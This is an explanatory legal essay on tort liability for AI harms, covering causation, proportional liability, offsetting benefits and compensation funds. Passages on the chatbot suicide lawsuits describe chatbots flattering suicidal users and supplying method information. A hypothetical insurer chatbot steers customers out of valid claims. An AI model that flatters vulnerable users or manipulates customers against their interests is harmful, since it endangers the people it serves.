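The nearest comparison is with the lawsuits that accuse social media companies of designing addictive apps. Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Mass Tort Cases to Highlight 2026 Trial Schedule* (2025) listed Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok as facing test trials in state and federal courts. The first case to reach a jury, in Los Angeles, concerned a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She blamed the apps for depression, distress about her body and suicidal thoughts. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial.

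Judge Carolyn Kuhl had allowed most of the claimants' experts to testify that features of the apps can contribute to mental illness in young people, leaving jurors to weigh the companies' criticisms of the research. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist, explained how the apps can become addictive. A therapist who had treated K.G.M. as a teenager described how closely her mood followed what happened to her online. The jury therefore heard both scientists' evidence about groups and testimony about K.G.M. from people who knew her, the same combination that toxic tort courts require.

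The companies' defense was much like OpenAI's. Meta argued that K.G.M. had serious difficulties at home before she used social media. The jury had to decide whether each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm, and her lawyers argued that it did not have to be the only cause. On March 25, 2026, the jurors found both companies liable. They awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages.

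That verdict shows that jurors can accept that a claimant had earlier problems and still find that a product contributed to her illness. It is less helpful for proving that a product caused a death. K.G.M. could testify about how the apps had affected her, and nobody had to decide whether a suicide broke the chain of causation. An app can also be a substantial factor in worsening someone's depression without being a substantial factor in her death.

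The largest verdict came in a case that did not require proof of individual causation. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for violating the state's consumer-protection law, which penalizes companies per violation rather than per injury. Bernard and Hendrix think a settlement Meta reached in August may have encouraged state attorneys general to sue other technology companies. Florida and the other states suing OpenAI are taking a similar approach.

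### Products, ideas and autonomous AI

A chatbot company can avoid strict product liability if its chatbot is not a product. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app," as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Mondaq describes the product question as still open after that ruling, which is fair in that the case never reached a final judgment. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State shooting, arguing that ChatGPT can't be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

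Judge Conway's distinction also affects causation, because a claimant has to connect the death to the chatbot's design and not just to something it wrote. Judge Kuhl gave jurors a similar instruction in Los Angeles, telling them not to hold the companies liable for what other users had posted. Design and content are easier to separate on social media, where a user writes the post and the company's software determines who sees it, than in a chatbot, whose design produces its words. If a model flatters a suicidal user because its developer trained it on users' approval, the flattering reply is both an expression and the result of a design choice. The claimants in San Francisco therefore emphasize features such as persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to agree with users. They will have difficulty showing how any one of these features, separate from the ideas discussed, changed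 what happened to one person.

Since January 1, 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." A company therefore cannot treat its model as an independent actor that breaks the chain of causation, as a human criminal sometimes does. Defendants can still raise the ordinary defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI's answer in *Raine* mostly relies on those defenses, so the law would change little there, even if it applies to a death that happened before it took effect.

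### Benefits to other users

No court appears to have weighed a chatbot's benefits to other users against the harm to someone who died. *Garcia* settled too early, and the San Francisco cases have not reached that point. The issue could come up in *Raine* under California's risk-benefit test. Once a claimant proves that the design caused the injury, the developer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The Raines also rely on the consumer-expectations test, which might avoid the comparison, but California judges can reject that test for products too complex for consumers to judge from everyday experience.

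If a jury weighs benefits, it should consider how the disputed feature helps the people who would lose it. Mathias Habib's father accepts that AI will help cure cancer and make people more productive, but says that "none of that happens in a chat with a fifteen-year-old." He is asking for a version of ChatGPT that does not talk to children, so the relevant benefits are those that children get from talking to it, including any suicides those conversations have prevented.

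In the closest California precedent, *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), parents sued a church whose pastors had counseled their son before his suicide. The state's highest court declined to require counselors who were not therapists to refer suicidal people to professionals, partly because it feared that liability would deter people from seeking help. OpenAI could make a similar argument about users who confide in ChatGPT. But the pastors worked for free, and the parents mainly faulted them for failing to act, whereas the Raines accuse OpenAI of selling a product that helped their son plan his death.

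## Paying by probability and subtracting benefits

Courts normally award full damages to a family that shows a 55% chance that a safer chatbot would have saved its child, and nothing to a family that shows a 45% chance. They could instead award each family its loss multiplied by that probability. They could also start from full damages and subtract the value of any good the chatbot did. Both changes would affect how much a developer owes, but not what counts as carelessness or a defect.

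### All, nothing or a fraction

Suppose the made-up system that cuts serious injuries from 100 to 60 has a defect, the defect caused 20 of the 60 injuries, and each injured user lost $1 million. If nothing distinguishes the 20 from the other 40, the probability that the defect caused a given user's injury is one in three. Under the ordinary rule, all 60 users lose their lawsuits. Under proportional liability, each recovers a third of the loss, or about $333,000.

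| Injuries the system caused | Probability for each of the 60 | Developer owes, all or nothing | Developer owes, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | $0 | $20 million |
| 30 | 50% | $0 | $30 million |
| 31 | 52% | $60 million | $31 million |
| 40 | 67% | $60 million | $40 million |

The proportional bill always matches the harm the system caused. The all-or-nothing bill is $20 million too low in the first row and $20 million too high in the last. One more injury can raise it from zero to $60 million.

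Fischer (1993), in *Proportional Liability*, distinguishes three versions of the idea. The table shows the version in which the company pays people after an injury. In another, the company pays everyone at risk before anyone is hurt, which here would mean sending each of the million users $20. In the last, the company puts the money into a fund or buys insurance, and people who later become ill or injured collect from that. Geistfeld, in *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability*, points out that if everyone were paid in advance, courts would face far more claims and injured people would get no more than anyone else.

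Most supporters would use proportional liability only where group statistics are the best evidence available, as they often are in toxic tort cases. If a court can tell from a driverless car's log why the car crashed and what a safer version would have done, it has no reason to award only a fraction of the damages.

### What courts have accepted

The best-known example of payment by probability comes from lawsuits over DES, a synthetic estrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. As many as six million women took it before a 1971 report linked it to a cancer in their daughters (Page, 2019, *Write This Down*). Hundreds of companies had sold chemically identical versions, and the daughters generally could not find out whose product their mothers had taken a generation earlier.

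In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let a woman whose mother had taken a drug sue a group of its manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market. A company could avoid liability by showing that it could not have made the drug her mother took. Each of the others paid according to its market share, so a company with 10% of the market owed 10% of her damages. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the court made clear that no company had to cover another's share. In 1989, New York's highest court held manufacturers liable for their market share even if the claimant clearly could not have taken their drug. By 2005, no more than 20 jurisdictions had ruled on market-share liability, according to Geistfeld, and nine of them had rejected it.

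Market-share liability helps a claimant who knows what kind of product injured her but not which company made it. This problem is rare in AI cases. The theory might fit a case where many companies offered identical copies of one freely downloadable model and nobody recorded whose copy gave the harmful answer.

Courts can also award damages for the loss of a chance. In 1911 an English court compensated a woman for losing the chance to win a beauty contest, and many US states now apply the same idea to medical malpractice. In 2008 Massachusetts's highest court upheld an award against a doctor who had failed to detect a patient's stomach cancer. The jury found that the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time of the mistake, so his family received 37.5% of the $875,000 in full damages for his death.

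English courts do not scale damages to the probability of causation in medical cases. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips of the UK Supreme Court describes a 13-year-old boy who hurt his hip falling out of a tree. A hospital took five days to diagnose the injury, and there was a 25% chance that prompt treatment would have prevented a permanent disability. The trial judge awarded the boy 25% of full damages, but the House of Lords awarded him nothing for the disability. It reasoned that the fall either had or had not made the disability inevitable, and that it probably had.

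If an AI diagnostic tool's mistake cuts a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 15%, her family could ask a Massachusetts court for 25% of the value of her life. The rule would most naturally apply to a negligent doctor who relied on the tool. A court would have to extend it to cover the tool's developer, and again to help the family with a 45% case against a chatbot company.

English courts have awarded damages by probability in one narrow group of asbestos cases. *Fairchild* (2002), which concerned workers with mesothelioma who had had several negligent employers, left open whether an employer that might not have caused the disease had to pay for all of it. The House of Lords answered that question in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). Mr Barker had breathed asbestos while working for two companies and later while self-employed, and one of the companies was insolvent. The lower courts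 made the other, Corus, pay all the damages, less 20% for his own carelessness. The House of Lords decided that Corus owed only its share of the total risk. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if an employer is liable for creating a risk, the risk is the damage. Different employers can be responsible for different amounts of it, just as people can hold different numbers of raffle tickets.

This decision made sick workers and their families bear the loss when employers were insolvent. In one of the companion cases, employers with neither money nor insurance accounted for 83% of Mr Patterson's period of exposure, so his estate could expect to collect only about 17% of his damages. Less than three months later, Parliament passed the Compensation Act 2006. Section 3 makes every negligent employer liable for the full damages in mesothelioma cases, though an employer that pays can seek contributions from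 the others. *Barker* still applies to other diseases within the exception. In a 2016 lung cancer case, six employers responsible for 35.2% of a man's asbestos exposure paid the same share of the damages.

The exception probably doesn't extend to AI, because the competing causes must have worked in the same way. Lord Hoffmann contrasted the asbestos cases with one about a premature baby who went blind. A hospital had negligently given him too much oxygen, but four other conditions he had could also have blinded him, and the House of Lords refused to treat the added risk as proof of causation. A chatbot's messages and a teenager's depression are also different kinds of cause, as are a software error and the drunk human driver who might have crashed instead.

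### Paying the wrong people

Proportional liability charges the developer the right total but pays every claimant the wrong amount. If the system caused 20 of the 60 injuries, those 20 people each receive $667,000 too little and the other 40 each receive $333,000 too much, for a total error of $26.7 million. The all-or-nothing rule produces a smaller total error, $20 million, because its only error is paying nothing to the 20 people the system injured. If the system caused 40 of the injuries, the totals are the same, but the all-or-nothing rule's error is paying 20 people who would have been injured anyway.

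Supporters can reply that the size of each error matters too. Under the ordinary rule, 20 people are each $1 million short, while no proportional award is wrong by more than $667,000. That reply is reasonable if we care more about avoiding large individual losses than about the total amount that goes to the wrong people.

Paying people who have not proved causation also seems to depart from the basic idea of tort law. Justice Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, objected that the daughters could collect without proof that any defendant "caused or even probably caused" their injuries. Geistfeld answers with an older California case, *Summers v. Tice*, in which two hunters negligently fired toward a third and one of them hit him. The court held both liable unless one could show that the shot wasn't his. According to Geistfeld, the injured man had proved his case against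 the two as a group. A DES daughter likewise proves her case against the manufacturers as a group, and they split the damages by market share.

That defense does not help most people suing over AI. The manufacturers all sold the drug, and one of them must have supplied the dose that caused the harm. In the running example, if the developer is not to blame, the user would have had an ordinary accident anyway, and there may be no other wrongdoer to group with the developer.

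Lord Hoffmann's approach, which treats the risk itself as the damage, has a different problem. Each asbestos employer only increased a worker's risk, but the made-up system lowers the average user's risk from 100 to 60 in a million, so its developer can argue that it created no risk on balance. A claimant can reply that the developer left out change A, which would have prevented 15 of the 60 injuries, and so raised the average risk from 45 to 60 in a million.

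Fischer objects that the probability depends on what other dangers are present. He imagines someone who negligently leaves a land mine in a road, with an 80% chance of killing a driver and causing a loss of $1 million. If nine other people also leave mines there, and one of the mines kills a driver but nobody knows whose it was, each person owes $100,000. With 100 people and 100 mines, each person owes $10,000, although each mine is as dangerous as before.

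This objection is strongest when several wrongdoers threaten the same person, such as a suicidal teenager who uses ten badly designed chatbots. It matters less when one developer's users also face ordinary accidents. A developer whose system causes 20 injuries owes $20 million under proportional liability, whether 40 or 400 other users would have been injured anyway. But going from 40 to 400 reduces each injured user's payment from $333,000 to about $48,000, which may not be enough to pay for a lawyer.

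### When nobody knows the probability

Proportional liability requires an estimate of how likely it is that the defendant caused the injury, and for a system with a net benefit there often isn't one. In asbestos cases, a court can make a rough estimate by comparing how long and how heavily each employer exposed the worker, because more exposure means more risk. The averages for the hypothetical system are consistent with it having caused any number of the 60 injuries, from none to all, so the proportional bill could be anything from $0 to $60 million.

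It makes more sense for a court to use the lowest probability the evidence allows than to settle on 50%. At 50%, the developer would owe $30 million whether its system had injured nobody or all 60 people. The lowest probability is zero for the system as a whole, but it is 60% for each injured teenager in the example where injuries among teenagers rise from 10 to 25. Those 25 teenagers would share $15 million, the value of the injuries the system must have caused in their group. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would receive $25 million.

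Basing damages on the minimum probability gives claimants a reason to look for better data. If the data are sound, the developer also never pays for more harm than it caused. However, the developer usually holds the data. If it has deleted or withheld records, a court could instead use the highest probability that fits the remaining evidence.

The probability of causation is easiest to find when the claim concerns a missing safety feature. For change A, the probability that its absence caused a given user's injury is 25%. Under the ordinary rule, the developer pays nothing for the 15 avoidable injuries. Under proportional liability, each of the 60 injured users receives $250,000, and the developer pays $15 million. Claims of this kind are probably the best use of proportional liability in AI cases, though no court appears to have tried it.

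### Class actions

A single injured user may not be able to afford an expert who can explain why a model failed. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position and share the cost. The court first has to decide whether the claims have enough in common.

AI can make it easier to show that many people's claims have a common cause. In 2011 the US Supreme Court threw out a class action by about 1.5 million women against Walmart, because many managers had made the decisions about pay and promotion. If one program had made all those decisions, the women could have tested it for bias and argued that it was the common cause. Claims about a chatbot's replies are harder to combine than claims about how the developer designed or trained the model, because a chatbot has a different conversation with every user and may answer the same question differently on two attempts.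 Claims over deaths and serious injuries are especially hard to combine because each raises its own questions about causation, and the San Francisco cases against OpenAI are individual lawsuits before one judge.

Sometimes a group can prove harm that none of its members can prove individually. Suppose an insurer's chatbot is biased toward talking customers out of valid claims worth $500 each. After using it, 10,000 customers drop their claims, but only 8,000 would have done so after using a neutral version. The bias caused at least 2,000 of those dropped claims, worth at least $1 million in total. But if it caused exactly 2,000, the chance that any one of the 10,000 customers dropped a claim because of it is only 20%. Rerunning the conversations with the neutral version may not identify the 2,000, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next.

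A court could order the insurer to pay $1 million, or $100 to each customer. The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed this kind of solution for toxic torts in 1984, but courts have been reluctant to adopt it. In the Walmart case, the Supreme Court rejected a plan to calculate the company's total liability from a sample of claims, calling it "Trial by Formula." It later let the workers in *Tyson Foods* rely on average times, but only because each worker could have used the same averages in his own lawsuit. The insurer's customers could not win individually with a 20% chance, so they probably could not win as a class either.

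Legislatures can avoid this problem by setting a fixed payment for everyone affected by a prohibited practice. Illinois does this when companies collect fingerprints or face scans without consent, and people can claim the payment without proving any further loss. A similar law could give every customer of the insurer a small sum for having dealt with a biased chatbot. It would work less well for serious injuries, where a fixed sum would be far too small for some people and a windfall for others.

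A class of all users would also include the people the system helped. If the system in the running example injured 20 people and saved 60, the developer could argue that its million users as a group had gained more than they lost. Whether that argument should reduce what the developer owes depends on the rules for subtracting benefits.

### Benefits to the injured person

Section 920 of the American Law Institute's 1979 Restatement gives the general rule. If the defendant's wrongful conduct harmed a claimant but also gave her a special benefit to the same interest, the court subtracts that benefit from her damages "to the extent that this is equitable."

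The Restatement's commentary describes a surgeon who has permission only to examine a patient's ear but operates on it. If the operation spares the patient future pain, the court can reduce the damages for the pain it caused. But a defendant who wrongfully flooded someone's land could not subtract the money the owner made by selling the ice that formed there. A man who knocks someone down also can't have the damages reduced because the victim missed a ship that later sank. *Offsetting Benefits* (Porat and Posner, 2014) explains a similar example about a plane by noting that the same kind of accident could just as easily make someone miss a safe flight and take one that crashes.

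The rules for subtracting benefits from damages have been described as "widely acknowledged to be a mess." When someone's spouse dies and they remarry, most courts don't subtract the new spouse's income, even though it replaces the lost income and so affects the same interest. Yet when a failed sterilization leads to an unplanned birth, most courts subtract the joy of raising the child, which is a different interest from the cost.

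Section 920 has occasionally come up in drug cases. In two Florida lawsuits in 2013, patients claimed that a Novartis drug had injured them. One had taken it to prevent bone fractures and said it had damaged her jaw. Federal judges refused to exclude evidence of the harm the patients would have suffered without the drug. Bexis, who writes for a drug-company defense lawyers' blog, found no other rulings directly on this question and argues that companies should raise the issue more often.

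Both claims were about warnings, which helps explain the rulings. The patients said that with a proper warning they would not have taken the drug, so the missing warning led to both its good and its bad effects. A patient who instead says the company should have sold a safer version could argue that the safer version would have given her the same benefit without the injury.

The same distinction would apply to a chatbot that talked a man out of suicide in January and gave him advice in June that put him in hospital. If he says a warning would have kept him from ever using it, the developer can answer that he would then have died in January. If he says instead that a safer version would have given him better advice in June, the developer can give the same answer only by showing that the safer version would not have talked him out of suicide.

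Someone who regularly rides in driverless taxis usually gets only a lower risk of a crash, and nobody can point to a crash she avoided, so it is doubtful that she has received a special benefit under section 920. A deduction must also be equitable, which prevents defendants from forcing a benefit on someone against her will. A pedestrian who never wanted driverless cars on her street could use this requirement to resist a deduction for her share of the safety gains.

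### Offsetting risks

Porat had proposed a related principle in 2007, based on the risks a person faces when making a decision. Suppose someone has to choose between two courses of action:

| | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Risk (chance × size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course A | 10% | $5,000 | $500 |
| Course B | 10% | $4,000 | $400 |

Choosing A is negligent because it creates $100 more risk than B. If the harm happens, the law makes the person who chose A pay the full $5,000. The harm happens one time in ten, so choosing A costs that person $500 on average, five times the extra risk. Porat would reduce the damages to $1,000, or 20% of the harm, so that the average cost is $100.

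If both risks threatened the same victim, paying by probability would give her $5,000 − $400 = $4,600, because course B would have cost her $400 on average. Porat's principle subtracts much more because it credits the defendant with avoiding course B's risk every time he chooses A, including the nine times in ten when A does no harm and he pays nothing.

The principle would matter to an AI developer when a safety feature has side effects. Suppose a cheap change C would have prevented 20 of the 60 injuries in the running example and caused 5 others. Leaving it out was negligent, since it would have prevented 15 more injuries than it caused. If simulations can identify the 20 people it would have protected, the developer owes them $20 million under current law. Under Porat's principle, the developer would owe them $15 million, or $750,000 each.

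The lower figure equals the net harm from the developer's decision. But the 20 people would receive $250,000 less than they lost because 5 strangers were lucky, and those strangers would contribute nothing.

### Benefits to strangers

Porat and Posner start from the principle that a wrongdoer should pay for the net harm he does to everyone. They imagine a driver who rushes a passenger with a heart attack to hospital and hits a pedestrian on the way. If the pedestrian loses 100 and the passenger gains 80, the net harm is 20. The driver could pay the pedestrian 20 and leave her to claim the other 80 from the passenger. Or he could pay her 100 and recover 80 from the passenger himself. Current law allows neither, so the driver bears the full 100.

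Applied without any conditions, the principle would be extremely generous to an AI developer whose system injured 20 people and saved 60. At $1 million per injury, the harm is $20 million and the benefit $60 million, so the developer would owe nothing. Porat and Posner set several conditions, however, and most claims over AI would fail at least one of them:

- The benefit has to be a gain to society and not just money moving from one person to another. An avoided injury easily passes this test.
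- The wrongful act must have made the benefit more likely. The system saved the 60 people, but its defect usually did not. A version with change A would have saved them as well.
- The court must be able to measure the benefit, but averages don't show how many people a system saved.
- The deduction should not discourage victims or beneficiaries from taking care, or favor people who cause injuries over people who provide the same benefit safely. If another developer spends $5 million to save 60 people without injuring anyone, a deduction that cancels the first developer's bill leaves the careful company $5 million worse off.

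Porat and Posner also note that this last distortion doesn't arise when someone charges for the benefit, because then liability comes out of profits. Waymo's passengers already pay for their benefits through fares, so subtracting those benefits from damages would reward Waymo twice. The argument doesn't apply to pedestrians, who don't pay Waymo for being safer.

If the alleged wrong is releasing the system at all, the developer can say that the wrong produced the benefits. But courts rarely accept such a claim, so deductions would matter mainly for trade-offs like change C, where the omission itself protected some people. Porat and Posner think courts should allow more deductions, but conclude that courts are often right to refuse them.

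The moral objection to subtracting benefits is that rescuing one person does not compensate another. The pedestrian whom Cruise's taxi dragged in San Francisco had the same injuries no matter how many other people avoided a crash that year. On this view, which philosophers call corrective justice, damages concern only what the wrongdoer did to the victim. Courts largely follow this view. They consider effects on other people when deciding whether someone acted reasonably, but not when setting damages.

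Porat and Posner find this view too narrow. They point to a case in which a contractor's mistake led a state to overpay a hospital. The contractor had to reimburse the state, but could then recover the money from the hospital. That solution worked because the hospital was easy to find and had money it was never entitled to. Nobody can identify most of the people a driverless car spares. Even if we could, it would be strange to charge them for not being run over, since they already had a right not to be.

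A developer might reply that the injured person also benefited, because the system made the streets safer for her before the accident. Porat and Posner describe similar reasoning in a Supreme Court case about Grand Central Terminal, whose owners received no compensation when a preservation law stopped them from building above the station. The Court suggested that the owners benefited from the law along with other New Yorkers. The developer's argument fails for anyone whose risk went up, such as cyclists in a city where driverless cars put them in more danger to protect passengers. The argument is stronger when everyone's risk has fallen, but a pedestrian who was safer before her accident still has to pay her hospital bills.

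## Compensation funds, insurance and immunity

A compensation fund can pay an injured person's hospital bills without a court finding that someone was careless or that a product was defective. Legislatures often pair such a fund with immunity, which protects the maker from some or all lawsuits. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986, is the main American model for a product that helps most people and injures a few.

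### Why Congress took vaccine claims out of the courts

In the early 1980s, parents blamed the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP) for seizures and disabilities in their children. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC*, families filed nine product liability suits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three domestic manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

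The news organization ProPublica reports that the cost per dose at public health clinics rose 5,000% in five years. Supplies ran so low that federal officials advised doctors to stop giving booster shots and save the vaccine for the most vulnerable babies. Each lawsuit concerned one injured child, and no court was responsible for estimating how many children would catch whooping cough if the last manufacturer also left the market. Some of the families were probably also wrong about the cause of the injury, because scientists have since traced some of the most severe forms of epilepsy to genetic mutations.

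### How a vaccine claim works

The program covers 16 types of vaccine. Anyone who wants more than $1,000 for an injury from one of them has to file a petition against the federal government before suing the manufacturer. Special masters, who work much like judges, decide the petitions without a jury. The money comes from a federal tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, so one dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine brings in $2.25.

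Petitioners don't have to prove negligence or a defect, but they do have to prove causation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes two ways to do this:

- The government publishes a table of injuries and the time within which each must begin, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines. If the petitioner's injury matches an entry, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause.
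- For any other injury, the petitioner needs a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect in her own case, and suitable timing. Lawyers call these the Althen factors, after a 2005 appeal. The court in that case also held that she doesn't need published studies to support her theory.

The second route is far easier than proving causation in a Texas drug case, where a claimant relying on group studies needs evidence of a doubled risk. A successful petitioner can recover medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The program pays $250,000 for a death and no punitive damages. It also pays lawyers' reasonable fees, even if the petition fails, provided the claim had a reasonable basis.

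A petitioner who dislikes the result can reject it and sue the manufacturer. She can also withdraw and sue if the special master hasn't decided within 240 days. But the 1986 Act limits what she can then sue for.

### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth

Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures after a DTP shot in 1992, when she was six months old. Her parents filed a petition with the federal vaccine compensation program in 1995, about a month after the health department had removed her seizure disorder from the program's table of injuries presumed to be caused by vaccines. They lost, rejected the judgment and sued the manufacturer, arguing that it could have sold a safer vaccine.

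The Act protects a manufacturer from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable" even though it made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. The wording comes from comment k, the Restatement's note on unavoidably unsafe products. Hannah's parents argued that the wording requires a court to decide in each case whether a safer design could have avoided the injury. The Supreme Court rejected that reading by six votes to two and held that the Act bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. Claims over a contaminated batch or a bad warning can still succeed.

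In his 2011 opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice Scalia treated the Act as a trade in which manufacturers fund compensation and avoid expensive lawsuits. He argued that taxing vaccines while still allowing design-defect claims would hardly bring manufacturers back into the market. Such claims have two useful functions, improving products and compensating injured people, and he reasoned that Congress had given these to federal agencies and the fund. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that this left nobody to ensure that manufacturers kept up with safer designs.

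A similar law for AI would remove the most promising kind of claim against a system with a net benefit. In the running example, the *Bruesewitz* rule would prevent the 15 people whom change A would have protected from suing over its absence, no matter how little the change would have cost.

### What the program has paid

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) administers the program and publishes monthly totals. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) shows that the program decided 26,670 petitions from 1988 to August 1, 2026, compensating 13,310 and dismissing 13,360. Petitioners received about $5.0 billion, and their lawyers received about $650 million in fees and costs.

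Recent petitioners have done better. Of those who filed between 2006 and 2024 and have a decision, 74% received money. HRSA says about one person is compensated for every million doses, but its own figures of 11,050 people compensated and 5.65 billion doses give nearly two per million.

Many of these payments don't show that a vaccine injured anyone. Settlements account for 59% of the payments, and the government doesn't concede causation when it settles. In another 36%, the government conceded that the petitioner was entitled to payment, and special masters or judges decided the remaining 5%. The number of awards is therefore not a reliable measure of how often vaccines cause harm, because it includes compromises as well as injuries.

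Vaccine injury petitions take two to three years on average. In September 2025, more than 3,400 were waiting, and the eight special masters, the most the law allows, were closing about 1,300 a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) reports that more petitioners are using the 240-day exit, which lets them withdraw and sue if their case is still undecided after that time. One lawyer had filed and then withdrawn about 320 cases so that his clients could sue, many of them over Merck's HPV vaccine, Gardasil.

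A separate fund compensates people injured by Covid-19 vaccines and other emergency products, whose makers have almost complete immunity except for willful misconduct. The fund doesn't require proof of fault, but HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by June 2026 the fund had decided 8,004 claims and found only 149 eligible, or less than 2%. It requires "compelling" scientific evidence of causation and gives people only one year to file. Many applicants missed the deadline or sent no records, so the stricter test doesn't explain the whole difference.

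### Criticisms and recent changes

The most common complaint is that a program meant to be quick and generous has become slow and adversarial. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has also accused the special masters of "extreme bias" in the government's favor, according to Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Injury Program Push Clashes With Policy Moves*. The 74% success rate makes extreme bias hard to believe, but the delay is real. The payments have also lost value, because the $250,000 limits date from 1986 and prices have roughly tripled since. The American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* defends the program but favors updating its compensation rules and hiring more people to decide claims.

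Others object that the program pays for injuries that vaccines didn't cause. A special master, George Hastings, wrote in 2016 that Congress had accepted paying for "some injuries that were not, in fact, truly vaccine-caused" when it set up the injury table. A presumption strict enough to exclude all such injuries would also deny compensation to many people whom vaccines did injure.

The health secretary has a great deal of power because he can add injuries to the table by regulation, and Kennedy has repeated the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism. Special masters rejected that claim in every test case drawn from more than 5,000 petitions. Peter Grossi, a legal scholar quoted in the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr.’s vaccine crusade put critical program and public health in danger*, estimates that one year of the most serious autism cases would cost the program over $30 billion, more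 than 100 times its annual revenue.

Kennedy hasn't added autism to the table, but he has changed much of what surrounds it:

- In January 2026 his department fired half the members of the commission that reviews proposed changes to the table, according to The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026).
- That month the government also stopped recommending several vaccines for all children, though a federal court blocked key parts of the change in March. Coverage under the program depends on such recommendations.
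- In July the department was preparing a table of injuries for Covid-19 vaccines, as Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* reports.
- In October it opened a clinic to study people who report health problems after vaccination and proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*.

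Congress could also end the arrangement. In February 2026, Senators Mike Lee and Rand Paul introduced a bill to remove vaccine makers' protection from liability (Washington Examiner, *Mike Lee and Rand Paul aim to repeal vaccine maker liability shield*, 2026). An AI fund would face the same political pressure, and its defenders would probably have less settled science to cite.

### Britain's insurer-first rule

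Britain has a simpler scheme for cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the people hurt, including the person in the driver's seat. They don't have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

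The insurer can reduce the payment if the injured person was also at fault. It owes nothing to someone who caused the accident by letting the car drive itself when that was inappropriate. It can also refuse to cover owners who tampered with the software or knowingly skipped a safety-critical update, though it must still pay other people who were injured.

The insurer takes over the product liability dispute and still has to prove a defect to get its money back. It is better equipped to do this than an injured cyclist because it can compare hundreds of crashes involving the same software, pay for experts and wait several years. If it fails, it bears the cost and eventually passes it on to everyone who buys insurance.

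Under the Act, courts also don't have to decide whether a human driver would have crashed too, which is a hard question. A victim has to show that the vehicle caused the accident, at least in part, and the fleet's safety record is no defense. But the Act doesn't define "caused." If a car brakes sharply for no reason and another car hits it from behind, the braking is surely part of the cause. But if it brakes for a child and the driver behind isn't looking, an insurer would argue that the car was present but didn't cause the crash.

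These rules have been in force since April 2021, but they originally applied only to vehicles on an official list, and ministers had listed none by the time Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act replaces the list with a system for authorizing self-driving vehicles, and the government has said it aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Britain's compensation rules have therefore barely been used, and there is no evidence yet of how insurers and manufacturers will divide the costs.

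### What an AI fund would pay for

In 2019 the American tort scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a fund, financed by manufacturers, that would replace lawsuits over bodily injuries from highly automated vehicles. The fund would cover injuries that arose from the vehicle's operation, much as workers' compensation covers injuries that arise from work. In 2017 the European Parliament had suggested compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund to cover injuries that no policy paid for.

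Every fund needs a rule for which injuries count as the system's doing. Suppose a fund pays $1 million for each qualifying injury in the running example and collects the money equally from the million users:

| What triggers payment | People paid | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| Any serious injury while using the system | 60 | $60 |
| Any serious injury to a teenage user | 25 | $25 |
| A replay shows that change A would have prevented the injury | 15 | $15 |

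Under the first rule, nobody has to investigate causation, but the fund becomes accident insurance because it would pay all 60 people even if the system had injured none of them.

The second works like the vaccine table. In the earlier breakdown by age, the system must have injured at least 15 of the 25 injured teenagers. The fund would pay all 25, so it would pay at most 10 people whom the system didn't injure. It would pay no adults, although the system may have injured some of them too.

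The third rule is the most accurate about change A, but using it is the most like a lawsuit, because someone has to run the simulations and the two sides will argue about the assumptions. A fund that uses this rule would save claimants much less time and money than a fund that uses one of the others.

A broad rule is workable for driverless cars, because a collision is a definite event and the car records it, but it is much harder to write one for chatbots. If a fund presumed that ChatGPT contributed to a suicide whenever the user had discussed suicide with it in the previous 24 hours, it would pay for some deaths that would have happened whatever the chatbot wrote, because so many users show signs of suicidal planning. Timing alone is weak evidence here for the same reason as in *W v Sanofi Pasteur*. A narrower rule might cover cases in which the chatbot gave a user information about methods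 after the company's own software had flagged the user as suicidal. That rule would be easier to justify, but applying it would come close to finding the product defective.

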